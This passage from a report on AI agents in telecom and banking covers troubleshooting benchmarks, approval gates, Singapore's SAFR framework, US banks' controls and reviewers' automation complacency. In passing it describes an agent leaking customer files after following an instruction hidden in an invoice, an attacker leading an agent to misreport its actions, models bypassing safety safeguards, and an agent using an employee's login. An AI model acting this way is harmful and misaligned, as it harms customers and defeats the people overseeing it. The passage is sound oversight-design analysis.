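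The agents averaged 0.93 on accurate tickets, 0.96 on tickets that named the wrong device and 0.91 on tickets that gave the wrong cause. An inaccurate ticket does little harm as long as there is a real fault, because the fault leaves traces the agent can find. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82.

The researchers then rewrote the 72 false tickets in different styles, without changing the networks. These are some of the averages for the three agents:

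| Style of the false ticket | Answers that reported a fault | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 5% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 16% | 9% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 19% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no addresses or device names | 47% | 22% |

Vague customer reports caused more problems than confident but wrong ones. If a ticket claims that a particular gateway keeps failing, the agent can test the gateway and reject the claim, but a complaint that the internet keeps "hiccuping" contains no specific claim to test. A helpdesk form that asks for the affected device or address might prevent some false diagnoses.

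The agents differed widely in ways the averages don't show. On the vaguest tickets, Claude Code ran out of its 20 turns in 49% of runs, and 74% of the answers it did give falsely reported a fault. Only about 13% of its runs ended with the correct conclusion. SADE falsely reported a fault in 34% of its answers to the same tickets and rarely ran out of turns. On the technical tickets, SADE did worse than Claude Code, with false diagnoses in 24% of its answers compared with 11%. The troubleshooting guides seem to keep the agent focused when a ticket is vague, but also give it more faults to suspect.

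The 0-to-1 scores leave out runs with no answer, so they overstate the performance of an agent that often fails to finish. Those runs made up 9% of all runs but accounted for 23% of the $1,525 that the researchers spent.

An operator can use its own ticket numbers to estimate how many false diagnoses its engineers would have to investigate. If 300 tickets a month described faults that didn't exist, there would be about 50 false diagnoses at a 17% error rate and about 140 at a 47% rate. However, the researchers wrote the test tickets, and real ones may be vague in different ways.

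### Following a procedure consistently

*TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stick to a set troubleshooting procedure when the details of a problem change. The researchers wrote 49 problem templates and generated 30 variants of each, about 1,470 in all, in English and Arabic. The agent could choose from seven useful tools and six distractors, such as a lookup of radio licences.

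Each template has an expected sequence of tool calls. For a misaligned radio beam, the agent should draw a coverage map, recommend a new setting and open a ticket. The score multiplies the share of expected steps made in the right order by a penalty for extra calls. An agent that makes all three calls but also looks up customers' usage has made four calls where three would do:

(3/3) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75

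The best of the eight models, Granite 3.3 8B, averaged 0.64 in English and 0.62 in Arabic. It followed the expected sequence exactly in 30% of cases in each language. Qwen 3 8B did so in 7% of cases in English and 15% in Arabic, and none of the others exceeded 5% in either language.

Llama 3 8B almost never followed the sequence exactly, but it was the second most consistent model in English. It mostly repeated similar wrong procedures. An operator that measures only consistency could easily mistake these repeated errors for reliability.

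The agents' final reports looked much better than their procedures. In English, the reports scored between 0.82 and 0.89 for similarity in meaning to a reference report. A report that is mostly right can score high on such a measure even if it names the wrong setting. An engineer who reads only the report may not notice that the agent skipped a check.

All eight models are small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results matter mainly to an operator that wants to run a small model on its own computers, and they are a poor guide to larger models. Like CTBench's evidence score, the scoring has the weakness of accepting only one procedure. An agent that opens the ticket before recommending a setting loses points, although the order may not matter.

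### Radio calculations and wrong units

*WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the calculations behind decisions about a radio network. It contains 1,392 textbook problems, 1,000 requests for network capacity and 1,000 requests from moving users, whose next position the agent has to predict.

GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested without tools, averaged 68.0%. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one raised this only to 69.5%. The researchers' own system, which has a calculator, a unit converter and a map of signal quality, scored 84.6%.

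Much of that gap comes from access to information rather than skill. The capacity problems depend on the signal quality at the user's location, which only the map tool provides. Models without the tool had to guess, and scored below 5% on that item. The textbook problems are a fairer comparison because each question contains all the necessary facts. On these, the system scored 81.0% and GPT-4o 60.3%, so the tools do seem to help. But Tong and colleagues built both the system and the test, and acknowledge that this may have favoured the system.

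They sorted GPT-4o's errors into four types:

| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 31% | Using an equation meant for another kind of signal |
| Broken chain of reasoning | 28% | Calculating the bandwidth correctly, then reporting it as the data rate |
| Wrong unit or scale | 23% | Confusing dBm with dBW |
| Arithmetic | 18% | Slipping on a logarithm |

Unit errors are the most dangerous. A power of 30 dBm is one watt, while 30 dBW is a thousand watts, so an answer with the wrong unit gets no credit. Otherwise, an answer within 1% of the true value gets full credit and one within 10% gets partial credit. GPT-4o's score fell from 68.0% to 51.8% under a strict test that allowed almost no rounding, which means that many of the answers such a test would reject are close enough to use.

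Unit errors almost disappeared when agents used tools. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a unit check in ordinary code takes so little effort that it is still worth keeping.

### Whether a repair causes new faults

None of the four tests above applies the agent's repair to see what happens. FaulT-Bench comes closest by using a grading model to judge whether the proposed repair would work, and the average scores were around 0.9 or higher. But a repair that fixes the reported fault can also break something else.

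Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, measured this damage. They started with a working network and listed its requirements, such as which addresses each router must or must not be able to reach. They then introduced one to eight faults and gave a model the faulty configuration files and the list of broken requirements. Software calculated where traffic would go after the model's proposed changes and counted the requirements that the changes had restored or newly broken. The 231 cases covered networks of 20 to 754 devices.

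These are the results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Cases fully fixed with no new faults | Requirements restored | Requirements newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47.2% | 13.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all the requirements broken before the repair or by it. If a fault had broken 1,000 requirements, a rate of 8.6% would mean the repair broke about 94 more, and a rate of 3.5% about 36. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 fully fixed almost the same share of cases, so an operator comparing only that figure would miss the difference in damage. Opus restored less but also broke less, so it might be the better choice where a rollback is difficult.

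The models had one attempt and no chance to test their changes, so an agent that can check its own work should do better. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) reports that agents fixed more faults and made safer changes than plain models. It also notes that this kind of offline analysis can't diagnose performance faults. The bad reroute in the valley would probably pass such a test, because the traffic still arrives by the third cable and the analysis doesn't show that the cable is too full.

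*ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changing an emulated network that was already carrying other customers' services. In one task, the agent had to add, move and remove sites for a 25-site customer. With an unrestricted command line, it got about 85% of the connections working but failed the task all six times. When it instead filled in a structured request that other software checked and carried out, it succeeded all six times and used about a ninth as many tokens. This suggests that the design of an agent's tools can matter as much as the choice of model.

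No other customer's service suffered in any of the 88 runs. This is encouraging, but the network kept each customer's traffic separate, so the agents had little opportunity to harm anyone else. The sample is also far too small to establish safety. With no damage in *n* runs, the true rate of damage could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, or 3.4% for 88 runs. Bracciale and colleagues suggest that a telecom network needs a rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that would take around 300,000 runs without damage.

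More tests of this kind are appearing. In *NetConfArena* (2026) and *NetAgentBench* (2026), agents configure a network over several turns, reading its state as they go. *NetConfArena* includes 480 tasks and 3,840 runs.

### Newer models and human engineers

OpenAI and other developers have released stronger models since most of these tests. GPT-6 Astra, which was used in the cryptocurrency test in an earlier section, is newer than any OpenAI model in the network tests. The scores are therefore better treated as a minimum for what current agents can do. The weaknesses may remain even as scores improve, since a better model can still lack evidence or receive a vague ticket.

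An operator can produce new scores itself, because Tseng and colleagues have released their scenarios and testing software. One full pass with three agents cost them about $165 and took 59 hours. The operator could add recordings of its own past faults, which would reflect its mix of suppliers, and of periods when the network was healthy but customers still complained.

A network operator should also test its engineers. Of the tests described here, only CTBench reports how people did on the same tasks. Five specialists split the 234 tasks, with one person working on each, and took 40 to 60 minutes per task. They found all the root causes 81% of the time, compared with 48% for the best agent. The gap was much smaller on paths, at 96% against 88%.

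These specialists missed about one root-cause task in five, and they may well be better than the engineer on duty at three in the morning. Tseng and colleagues did not test engineers on the vague tickets, and a tired engineer may also mistake a harmless oddity in a healthy network for a fault. Giving engineers the same faults and their usual amount of time would show whether an agent that is right half the time is less accurate than the engineers who do the work now, and by how much.

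## Deciding what an agent may do without approval

An agent that diagnoses only half of all faults correctly can still be useful if its mistakes can't do much damage. Banks and telecom operators limit the damage by deciding which actions must pass an approval gate, a check by a person or independent software before the action takes effect. They have to decide action by action, because the same agent may look up a customer's address, draft a letter and freeze an account.

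### Listing and rating the actions

Deciding what an agent may do without approval should start with a list of what its login and tools permit, which may be more than its designers intended. An agent that reviews bills through a general staff account might also be able to change a supplier's bank details. Some actions are harmless separately but risky together. An agent that can read customer files and send email can leak those files, for instance if it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice.

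The bank or operator then rates each action by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse it, and how soon anyone would notice. Based on these ratings, it gives the agent one of four kinds of authority:

- Read only. The agent looks things up and reports what it finds.
- Propose. The agent drafts a change, and a person carries it out.
- Act after approval. The agent carries out the change itself once a person agrees.
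- Act alone within limits. The agent doesn't have to ask, but it can't exceed a fixed amount, number or area.

An agent that only proposes changes needs no write access, so it can't make a change by mistake. An agent that acts after approval has write access, so other software has to hold each change back until someone approves it. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* describes an agent of this second kind that BNY has used to fix security flaws, which writes the code and then asks a human manager for approval.

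Here is how a bank and a telecom operator might rate six actions:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Reversible? | When a mistake shows | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's past alerts | Low | Nothing to reverse | When someone uses the answer | Read only |
| Ask a customer for a missing payslip | Low | No | Within a day | Act alone, one request per file |
| Close an alert | High | Only until the money moves | After months, if ever | Act after approval |
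| Tilt an antenna by two degrees | Low | Yes | Within minutes | Act alone, one mast at a time |
| Change a route on a central router | High | Yes, unless the change cuts the router off | Within seconds | Act after approval |
| Delete old configuration backups | High | No | When someone needs one | Propose |

An action that is easy to reverse can still be unsafe to delegate if errors take too long to detect, so the time to detection needs its own rating. For example, staff can reopen a closed alert with one click, but they won't do so without a reason to doubt the decision, and that may come too late.

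Limits have to apply to totals as well as single actions. An agent that can pay up to $1,000 without approval can make fifty payments of $900 unless the bank also sets a daily maximum. Limits may also have to depend on conditions, since the reroute in the valley was safe at three o'clock but not at six.

Some US banks distinguish between reading and acting when deciding what their customers' agents may do. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Citigroup does not let such agents log in to accounts but offers limited read-only access through approved providers, and the brokerage Charles Schwab is developing connections that can retrieve balances but not move money. IBTimes UK also reports that Brian Moynihan, who runs Bank of America, wants a person involved in any payment out of an account. A bank can give its own agents more freedom because it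 can test them first.

### Matching safeguards to authority

The more an agent can do, the more safeguards it needs. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, turn this principle into a detailed scheme for agents in network and IT operations. For each of four levels of authority, they specify a "contract" with five parts:

C = (T, R, G, U, B)

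T is the set of tools the agent can use, R the evidence it has to collect, and G the gates it can't bypass. U covers staged rollout, rollback and audit, while B is a set of budgets. The four levels are separate from TM Forum's autonomy levels. In simplified form, they are:

| Level | Tools | Required evidence | Gates | Rollout, rollback and audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search and summaries | Findings linked to their sources | Removal of sensitive data, required citations | Record of searches |
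| Analyst | Also diagnostic tools | Competing theories, checked for contradictions | Rules for stopping and escalating, no unsupervised changes | Report that includes rejected theories |
| Planner-executor | Also drafting changes and making approved, safe ones | The exact change, its risk and a way to reverse it | Checks against policy and network requirements | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record |
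| Closed loop | Continuous monitoring and a narrow range of actions | What triggered each action and whether service recovered | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback | Signed log, regular audits of repeated actions |

The budgets limit the agent's tool calls, text processing, time and risk of breaking a rule. When a budget runs out, the agent has to stop and hand over its evidence trace, a record of what it looked up, received and did. It also has to stop if required evidence is missing or its readings keep contradicting each other. In FaulT-Bench, one agent ran out of turns in almost half its runs on the vaguest tickets and gave no answer. If it had handed over its trace, an engineer could at least have continued from there.

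At the planner-executor level, software outside the model decides whether a change can go ahead. The change has to comply with the operator's policies, keep the network's requirements intact and score below a set risk limit. Bilal and colleagues suggest this score:

Risk = α × reach + β × novelty + γ × (1 − test coverage)

Reach is the share of the network that the change could affect. Novelty measures how far the change differs from changes known to be safe, and test coverage is how thoroughly the operator's tests exercise the settings involved. The operator chooses the weights α, β and γ.

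Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 1, all the weights are 1, and the limit is 0.5. Correcting the mistyped setting in the valley might have a reach of 0.2, a novelty of 0.1 and a test coverage of 0.9. Its score would be 0.4, so the agent could go ahead. Rerouting traffic through the third cable might have a reach of 0.3, a novelty of 0.5 and a test coverage of 0.4. Its score would be 1.4, so an engineer would have to decide.

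In a weighted sum, a good score on one measure can offset a bad one on another. With these numbers, a familiar and fully tested change to half the network would score exactly 0.5 and pass. An operator should probably also limit the number of devices an agent can change at once.

A change to a network can cause problems partway through even if the final state is sound. Suppose router A sends traffic straight to the internet, router B sends its traffic through A, and the agent has to swap these roles. If it changes A first, the two routers send traffic back and forth to each other, and none reaches the internet until the agent changes B as well. Changing B first avoids this. Bilal and colleagues therefore require every intermediate state, as well as the final one, to meet the network's requirements.

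They also have a rule for vague instructions. If two different changes pass every check but would route some traffic differently, the agent has to ask which one the operator wants. For example, an operator might tell an agent to block guests from a payment server but let technicians in, without saying whether to admit technicians who use the guest network.

When a person has to approve a change, the agent submits the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the checks already done, the rollout and rollback plans, and links to the evidence. This is easier to review than a long chat transcript.

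These gates check only what their designers included, so a gate that doesn't check cable capacity would approve the bad reroute in the valley.

### Strong evidence for diagnosis, little for changes

Bilal and colleagues also reviewed the research up to August 2026 to see whether safeguards had kept pace with authority. They kept 185 sources, of which only 28 directly tested language-model software on network or IT operations. Thirteen of those tested working systems:

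| What the system does | Systems | Tested in or connected to live operations |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and summarises | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses problems | 7 | 6, including an early prototype |
| Proposes changes or makes limited ones | 5 | 1 |

No study tested the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. One of the five systems that could make changes completed Linux administration tasks in a sandbox, a test environment where mistakes couldn't reach a live service. This shows that the agent can operate the tools, but not whether it would recover from a bad change in a live network.

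Researchers have tested diagnosis much more, but the results are often poor. On one set of 335 failures in large companies' IT systems, the best agent in the original tests fully solved only a small fraction of the cases.

The review can't include tests that companies keep private, and no second person independently screened the studies. It covers only 13 systems, so one or two more could noticeably change the proportions. The live systems at Deutsche Telekom and Telstra don't provide the missing evidence, because neither company has published an error rate.

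Operators seem to lack this evidence. In a survey by TM Forum and IBM, 72% of operators believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it, according to TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*. Guy Lupo, TM Forum's lead on trustworthy AI, told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted." TM Forum has started a certification scheme in which it asks operators for such evidence. At its October hackathon, the winning team showed software that stopped agents at preset limits and passed the decision to a person, though only in a simulated network.

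The contracts are also unproven as a complete scheme, and Bilal and colleagues present them as a template. Many of their parts are much older than AI agents. Network engineers have long used software to check configurations before a change and introduced risky changes in stages.

### SAFR, Singapore's framework for finance

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published a framework for AI agents in finance called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act. The framework is for agents that take actions such as making payments or filing regulatory reports, rather than ones that only advise.

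Under SAFR, an agent has to declare what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components that handle this declaration:

1. The identity component confirms that the request comes from a registered agent.
2. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply, such as the bank's policies, regulatory requirements and the customer's instructions.
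3. The disposition engine compares the action with those rules. It then denies the action, escalates it to a person, carries it out, or carries it out and flags it for review.
4. The audit log records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving signs.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists the five factors that influence the outcome: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Neither this list nor Bilal and colleagues' risk score includes how soon a mistake would be noticed. A bank that uses either one for alerts should probably add that factor.

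The security company's bill from an earlier section shows which errors such a checkpoint can catch. Suppose the bank lets its agent pay known suppliers up to $10,000 without approval. An agent that reads the file correctly proposes the correct $7,400, which goes through. An agent that misses the earlier $5,000 payment proposes $12,400, which exceeds the limit, so the checkpoint sends it to a person. But an agent that overlooks the amendment's start date proposes $7,800, which is under the limit, so the bank overpays by $400.

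The bank needs a rule that tests the evidence to catch the smaller error, for instance by recalculating the total from the contract. SAFR provides for checks on authorisation and spending limits as well as checks on the quality of evidence. Boksic notes that the former give fixed answers, while the latter often give probabilities. Checks on evidence can therefore make mistakes too.

Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) compares the checkpoint to a machine-speed version of the "four-eyes" rule, under which two people must approve an action. The comparison is only partly right, because a second person may notice something that no rule covers, such as a bill for security guards at a branch that closed last year. Software, however, applies its rules to the thousandth payment in the same way as to the first.

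A bank can build the declaration into the agent or use a gateway to intercept the agent's requests to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The built-in version relies on the agent's account of what it did. SAFR acknowledges that an attacker could get an agent to produce a false but consistent account, as Boksic points out. A gateway is harder to deceive because it receives the actual request. Boksic's article promotes a company that sells software for recording such traffic, but the argument for an independent record is sound.

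SAFR also criticises how institutions now call in a person, often with just an email or a dashboard flag that has no deadline and no audit record. A better procedure would name the person responsible, set a deadline and specify what happens if nobody replies. If nobody replies about a supplier's bill, the agent can wait, but for a network fault the operator might let it take one small, reversible step to restore service.

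The framework is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. A later section covers the binding rules. MAS says companies have already applied SAFR to payments, document review and client communications. Its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), gives no figures for how many bad actions the checkpoint stopped or let through.

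### What US banks restricted in November 2026

In November 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening the limits on their internal agents, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to incidents at technology companies in which AI models had got past safety controls. No bank had suffered such an incident.

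Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some of the measures had more support than others:

| Measure | Sources | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems | 4 | An error spreading to essential services |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent | 4 | A faulty agent continuing to work |
| Keeping passwords and activity records away from agents | 3 | An agent gaining more access or altering the evidence |
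| Restricting agents' credentials | 2 | An agent using systems it doesn't need |
| Isolating test environments | 2 | A test affecting live operations |
| Limiting how long an agent can run | 1 | A long chain of errors |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 | One error repeating across many cases |
| Testing backup processes | 1 | Work stopping when the agent does |

The article doesn't specify which banks took each measure or how many did. It is good evidence of the direction banks are taking but doesn't establish an industry standard.

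Credentials matter most in grading an agent's actions. If a bank decides an agent may only read payment records, the agent's login must prevent it from writing to them, because an instruction in its prompt may not hold. Banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login. Such an agent would have all the employee's permissions, and the log would show the employee's name.

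Time and workload limits are useful because they don't require anyone to predict the error. If an agent misreads a rule, a limit of 200 closures a day means it can wrongly close at most 200 alerts before the next daily review.

A kill switch is difficult to design because stopping an agent partway through a task can leave the work half done. If an operator disconnects an agent that has removed an old network route but not yet added the new one, the network stays broken. Staff therefore need to know what the agent was doing and which processes it had started. According to four of the sources, banks' reviews cover those processes.

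Someone also has to take over the work when an agent is shut down. In the earlier example, the agent closed 8,830 of 10,000 alerts and left 1,170 for investigators. If the bank has reduced its staff to match, shutting the agent down leaves the remaining investigators with more than eight times as many alerts. Banks are testing backup processes for financial-crime reviews, fraud detection and loan processing.

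### A gate applied to 100 faults

Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses 48 of 100 network faults, about the same share as the best agent in CTBench. It proposes a repair for every fault, and each repair is right only if the diagnosis is. A gate then blocks 90% of the wrong repairs and 5% of the right ones. Both percentages are assumptions.

Right repairs that pass: 48 × 0.95 ≈ 46

Wrong repairs that pass: 52 × 0.10 ≈ 5

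Faults left for engineers: 100 − 46 − 5 = 49

The gate raises the share of right repairs among those carried out from 48% to about 90%, and engineers have about half as many faults to deal with at first. They may later have to deal with the five bad repairs too. The result depends heavily on how many wrong repairs the gate catches:

| Wrong repairs blocked | Right repairs made | Wrong repairs made | Faults left for engineers |
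|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| 50% | 46 | 26 | 28 |
| 80% | 46 | 10 | 44 |
| 90% | 46 | 5 | 49 |

An operator can't assume that its gate will reach 90%, because a gate that checks only whether the agent has permission would let through any wrong repair made with permitted actions. The operator can measure the real figure by testing the gate on a mix of repairs known to be right or wrong.

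The agent and engineers together might not do better than the engineers alone. The specialists in CTBench found all the causes 81% of the time. If engineers matched that rate on the remaining 49 faults, they would solve about 40, bringing the total to about 86 out of 100, compared with 81 without the agent. But the remaining faults may well be harder than average, and if engineers solved fewer than about 72% of them, the total would fall below 81.

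CTBench counts an incomplete diagnosis as wrong, but a repair based on one might do no harm, so the example is probably too harsh on the agent in that respect. It is too generous in another respect, because an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still repair it badly.

### When waiting for approval costs more than it saves

The case for letting an agent act alone is strongest when there are too many decisions for people to make. At ten minutes per review, approving T-Mobile's 30,000 storm changes would have taken about 70 engineers working around the clock for three days. Shorter reviews would need fewer people but might catch few errors. In practice, people have to approve the rules and limits in advance and let the software make the individual changes.

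Speed matters too, but how much depends on what a bad repair would cost. In the example, the gate passes 46 good repairs and 5 bad ones. Suppose human approval would delay each repair by 20 minutes and catch all five bad ones. Skipping it would restore service 20 minutes sooner in 46 cases, which saves 920 minutes of disruption. If every fault affects the same number of customers, acting alone is better as long as each bad repair causes less than this much extra disruption:

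920 / 5 = 184 minutes

If the software reverses a bad antenna tilt in five minutes, the disruption is well under three hours. A bad change to a central router could cut off far more customers than the original fault, so waiting for an engineer makes sense. The calculation also somewhat understates the case for letting the agent act without approval, because a real approver would probably miss some bad repairs.

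At three in the morning, approval may take an hour instead of 20 minutes, which raises the break-even point to about nine hours. This seems to favour giving the agent more authority at night, but the delay does less harm then because fewer customers are using the network, and fewer staff are awake to notice if a repair goes wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent switch traffic to a backup cable at night, if the cable has room, and leave the permanent repair for the morning.

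In bank compliance review, speed is usually a weaker argument for letting an agent act without approval. MAS justifies automatic checkpoints partly on the grounds that agents act too fast for people to intervene, but a bank can often choose how fast its agent works. A supplier's bill due in 30 days can wait a day for approval. Stopping a fraudulent payment is more urgent, so the bank might let the agent hold the payment for an hour while a person reviews it.

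For banks, the volume of work is a better argument for letting an agent act without approval. If a person has to approve all 8,830 closed alerts, the agent still saves the time spent gathering records, but much of the time spent on decisions remains. The bank could let the agent close a narrow group of alerts on its own, such as those caused by a customer's regular salary payment, and require approval for the rest.

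A bank or operator can also give an agent more authority as evidence of its reliability builds up. It can start an action at "propose" and count how often staff reject the agent's proposals. This requires many proposals, because even 300 without a harmful error are compatible with a true harmful-error rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for tilting antennas but not for changing central routers. If the model or its tools change, the earlier count no longer applies, and the action should go back to needing approval until the agent passes the tests again.

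## Checking the agent's work

Human approval prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the agent's errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Yet people who review the work of a usually reliable machine can miss most of its mistakes, and they may become less careful as the agent improves.

### Why reviewers miss errors

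Automation complacency is the tendency of people to check less carefully when a machine is usually right. Researchers described it decades before language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of mistake people make with automated advice: following wrong advice, and overlooking a problem the machine did not flag. An analyst might close an alert because the agent's draft recommends it, or miss a second suspicious account because the draft doesn't mention it. The second mistake is harder to avoid because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

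Checking feels pointless when errors are rare. If only one file in 100 contains an error, a reviewer can work for days without finding anything. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) quotes one regular AI user as saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Attention also fades over a shift, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Agents also write fluently, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. If an agent explains a student's nine cash deposits as wages, that sounds sensible, and the reviewer has to think of other explanations without prompting.

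People skip checks more often when they have a lot on their minds, and agents may add to that load. Compliance leaders told KPMG that summary tools had cut the time to prepare a case from 45 minutes to seconds. But analysts get to know a customer by gathering the records themselves. If they receive a summary instead, they have to choose to open the records, and they may have more cases waiting.

Reviewers may also lose their skills over the years. Once a machine takes over the routine work, people get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in the 1980s as one of the "ironies of automation". An engineer who hasn't diagnosed a routing fault for a year may not see why the agent's explanation for slow mobile service in a valley is wrong.

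### What bankers say

In June, the trade paper American Banker reported that bank leaders were starting to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time (Crosman, 2026, *Another potential AI problem*). In October, it reported that bank leaders and academics were warning about "cognitive surrender" to AI (Campbell, 2026, *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*).

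Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) surveyed 230 US banking professionals. When asked which human factor most threatened the safe use of AI, 34% chose automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to defer to the machine, and 27% chose badly designed incentives. These figures reflect opinions and do not measure how often reviewers miss errors. The two problems are connected, because an analyst judged by how many cases they close has little reason to spend an hour disagreeing with the agent.

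Deloitte warns that human oversight can become "ceremonial" and treats a falling override rate as a warning sign. The rate is easy to track but hard to interpret, because it also falls when the agent improves. To tell which has happened, a bank needs to know how many errors the agent made.

### Experiments with human reviewers

Dissanayake and colleagues ran one of the closest experiments so far, although with programmers rather than bank staff. They gave 36 people six Python tasks each and a coding agent to help. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a defect that an automatic check detected, and in the remaining two it had one that the check missed. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

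Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A bank would therefore learn very little from asking reviewers how confident they are. The time they spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference was presumably time spent fixing the defect.

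A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came right after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. If the pattern holds, an occasional obvious mistake won't keep a reviewer alert through a long run of correct files.

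Participants resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw their results in between, so either the feedback or the practice could explain the improvement. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Four of the six tasks contained a defect, a far higher rate than a bank would expect in its files. That should have made the participants more suspicious than an analyst normally is. But most of them were not expert programmers, and none risked a reprimand.

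In an experiment reported by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. They followed the advice about 55% of the time in both cases, so they often disagreed with the AI, but no more often when its advice was discriminatory.

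In a study of loan decisions described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), people improved the outcome mainly when they overrode an algorithm that had contradicted itself. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. A bank therefore shouldn't respond to complacency among its reviewers by setting a quota of overrides.

Reminding people they are responsible may not help much either. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a hiring experiment in which such reminders had no benefit. It also describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, though almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias.

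Human approval can also change how much people trust an AI's output. In a field experiment at a large European savings bank, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that customers were more likely to follow investment advice when a banker had the final say over the AI's recommendation. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice. But if a banker approves advice without reading it properly, customers may trust it more for no good reason.

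### A better agent and less careful reviewers

Suppose an agent makes errors in 40 of 1,000 files, and reviewers who read every file catch half of them. The bank then buys an agent that makes only 10 errors. Reviewers find so few mistakes that they start to skim, and they catch only a fifth of the errors.

| | First agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Files with an error | 40 | 10 |
| Share caught by reviewers | 50% | 20% |
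| Errors caught | 20 | 2 |
| Errors left | 20 | 8 |
| Reviews per error caught | 50 | 500 |

The bank is better off, with 8 remaining errors instead of 20, but its 1,000 reviews now catch only two. At ten minutes per file, the reviews take about 167 hours, or about 83 hours per error caught, compared with about 8 hours before.

A smaller improvement in the agent could bring no benefit at all. The number of errors left is:

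Errors left = errors made × (1 − share caught)

If the new agent made 25 errors and reviewers caught a fifth, 20 would remain, the same as with the first agent. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruitment, suggests that people and AI together may sometimes do best with a lower-quality AI, because it keeps the people attentive. That can't happen with the numbers in the table, since the better agent makes only 10 errors in total. The bank should choose the better agent and find a better use for the 167 hours.

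### Better uses of the reviewers' time

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 files are difficult, with several amendments or conflicting records, and contain 8 of the 10 errors. Reviewers could spend 50 minutes on each of 200 files instead of 10 minutes on all 1,000. If this more careful review catches three quarters of the errors, the same 167 hours could produce these results:

| What reviewers check | Errors in those files | Errors caught |
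|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 files, quickly | 10 | 2 |
| 200 files at random, carefully | 2 on average | 1.5 on average |
| The 200 difficult files, carefully | 8 | 6 |

Weighting the sample by risk catches the most errors here, but only because the bank knows which files are difficult. If its risk score leaves out small bills in foreign currencies, reviewers will never see an agent's currency mistakes on them. Only the random sample gives every file a chance of review, so it can reveal kinds of error that nobody predicted. It needs to be fairly large, because about one in nine random samples of 200 files would contain none of the 10 errors. A sensible plan is to spend most of the review time on risky files and some on random ones, and to keep the two sets of results separate.

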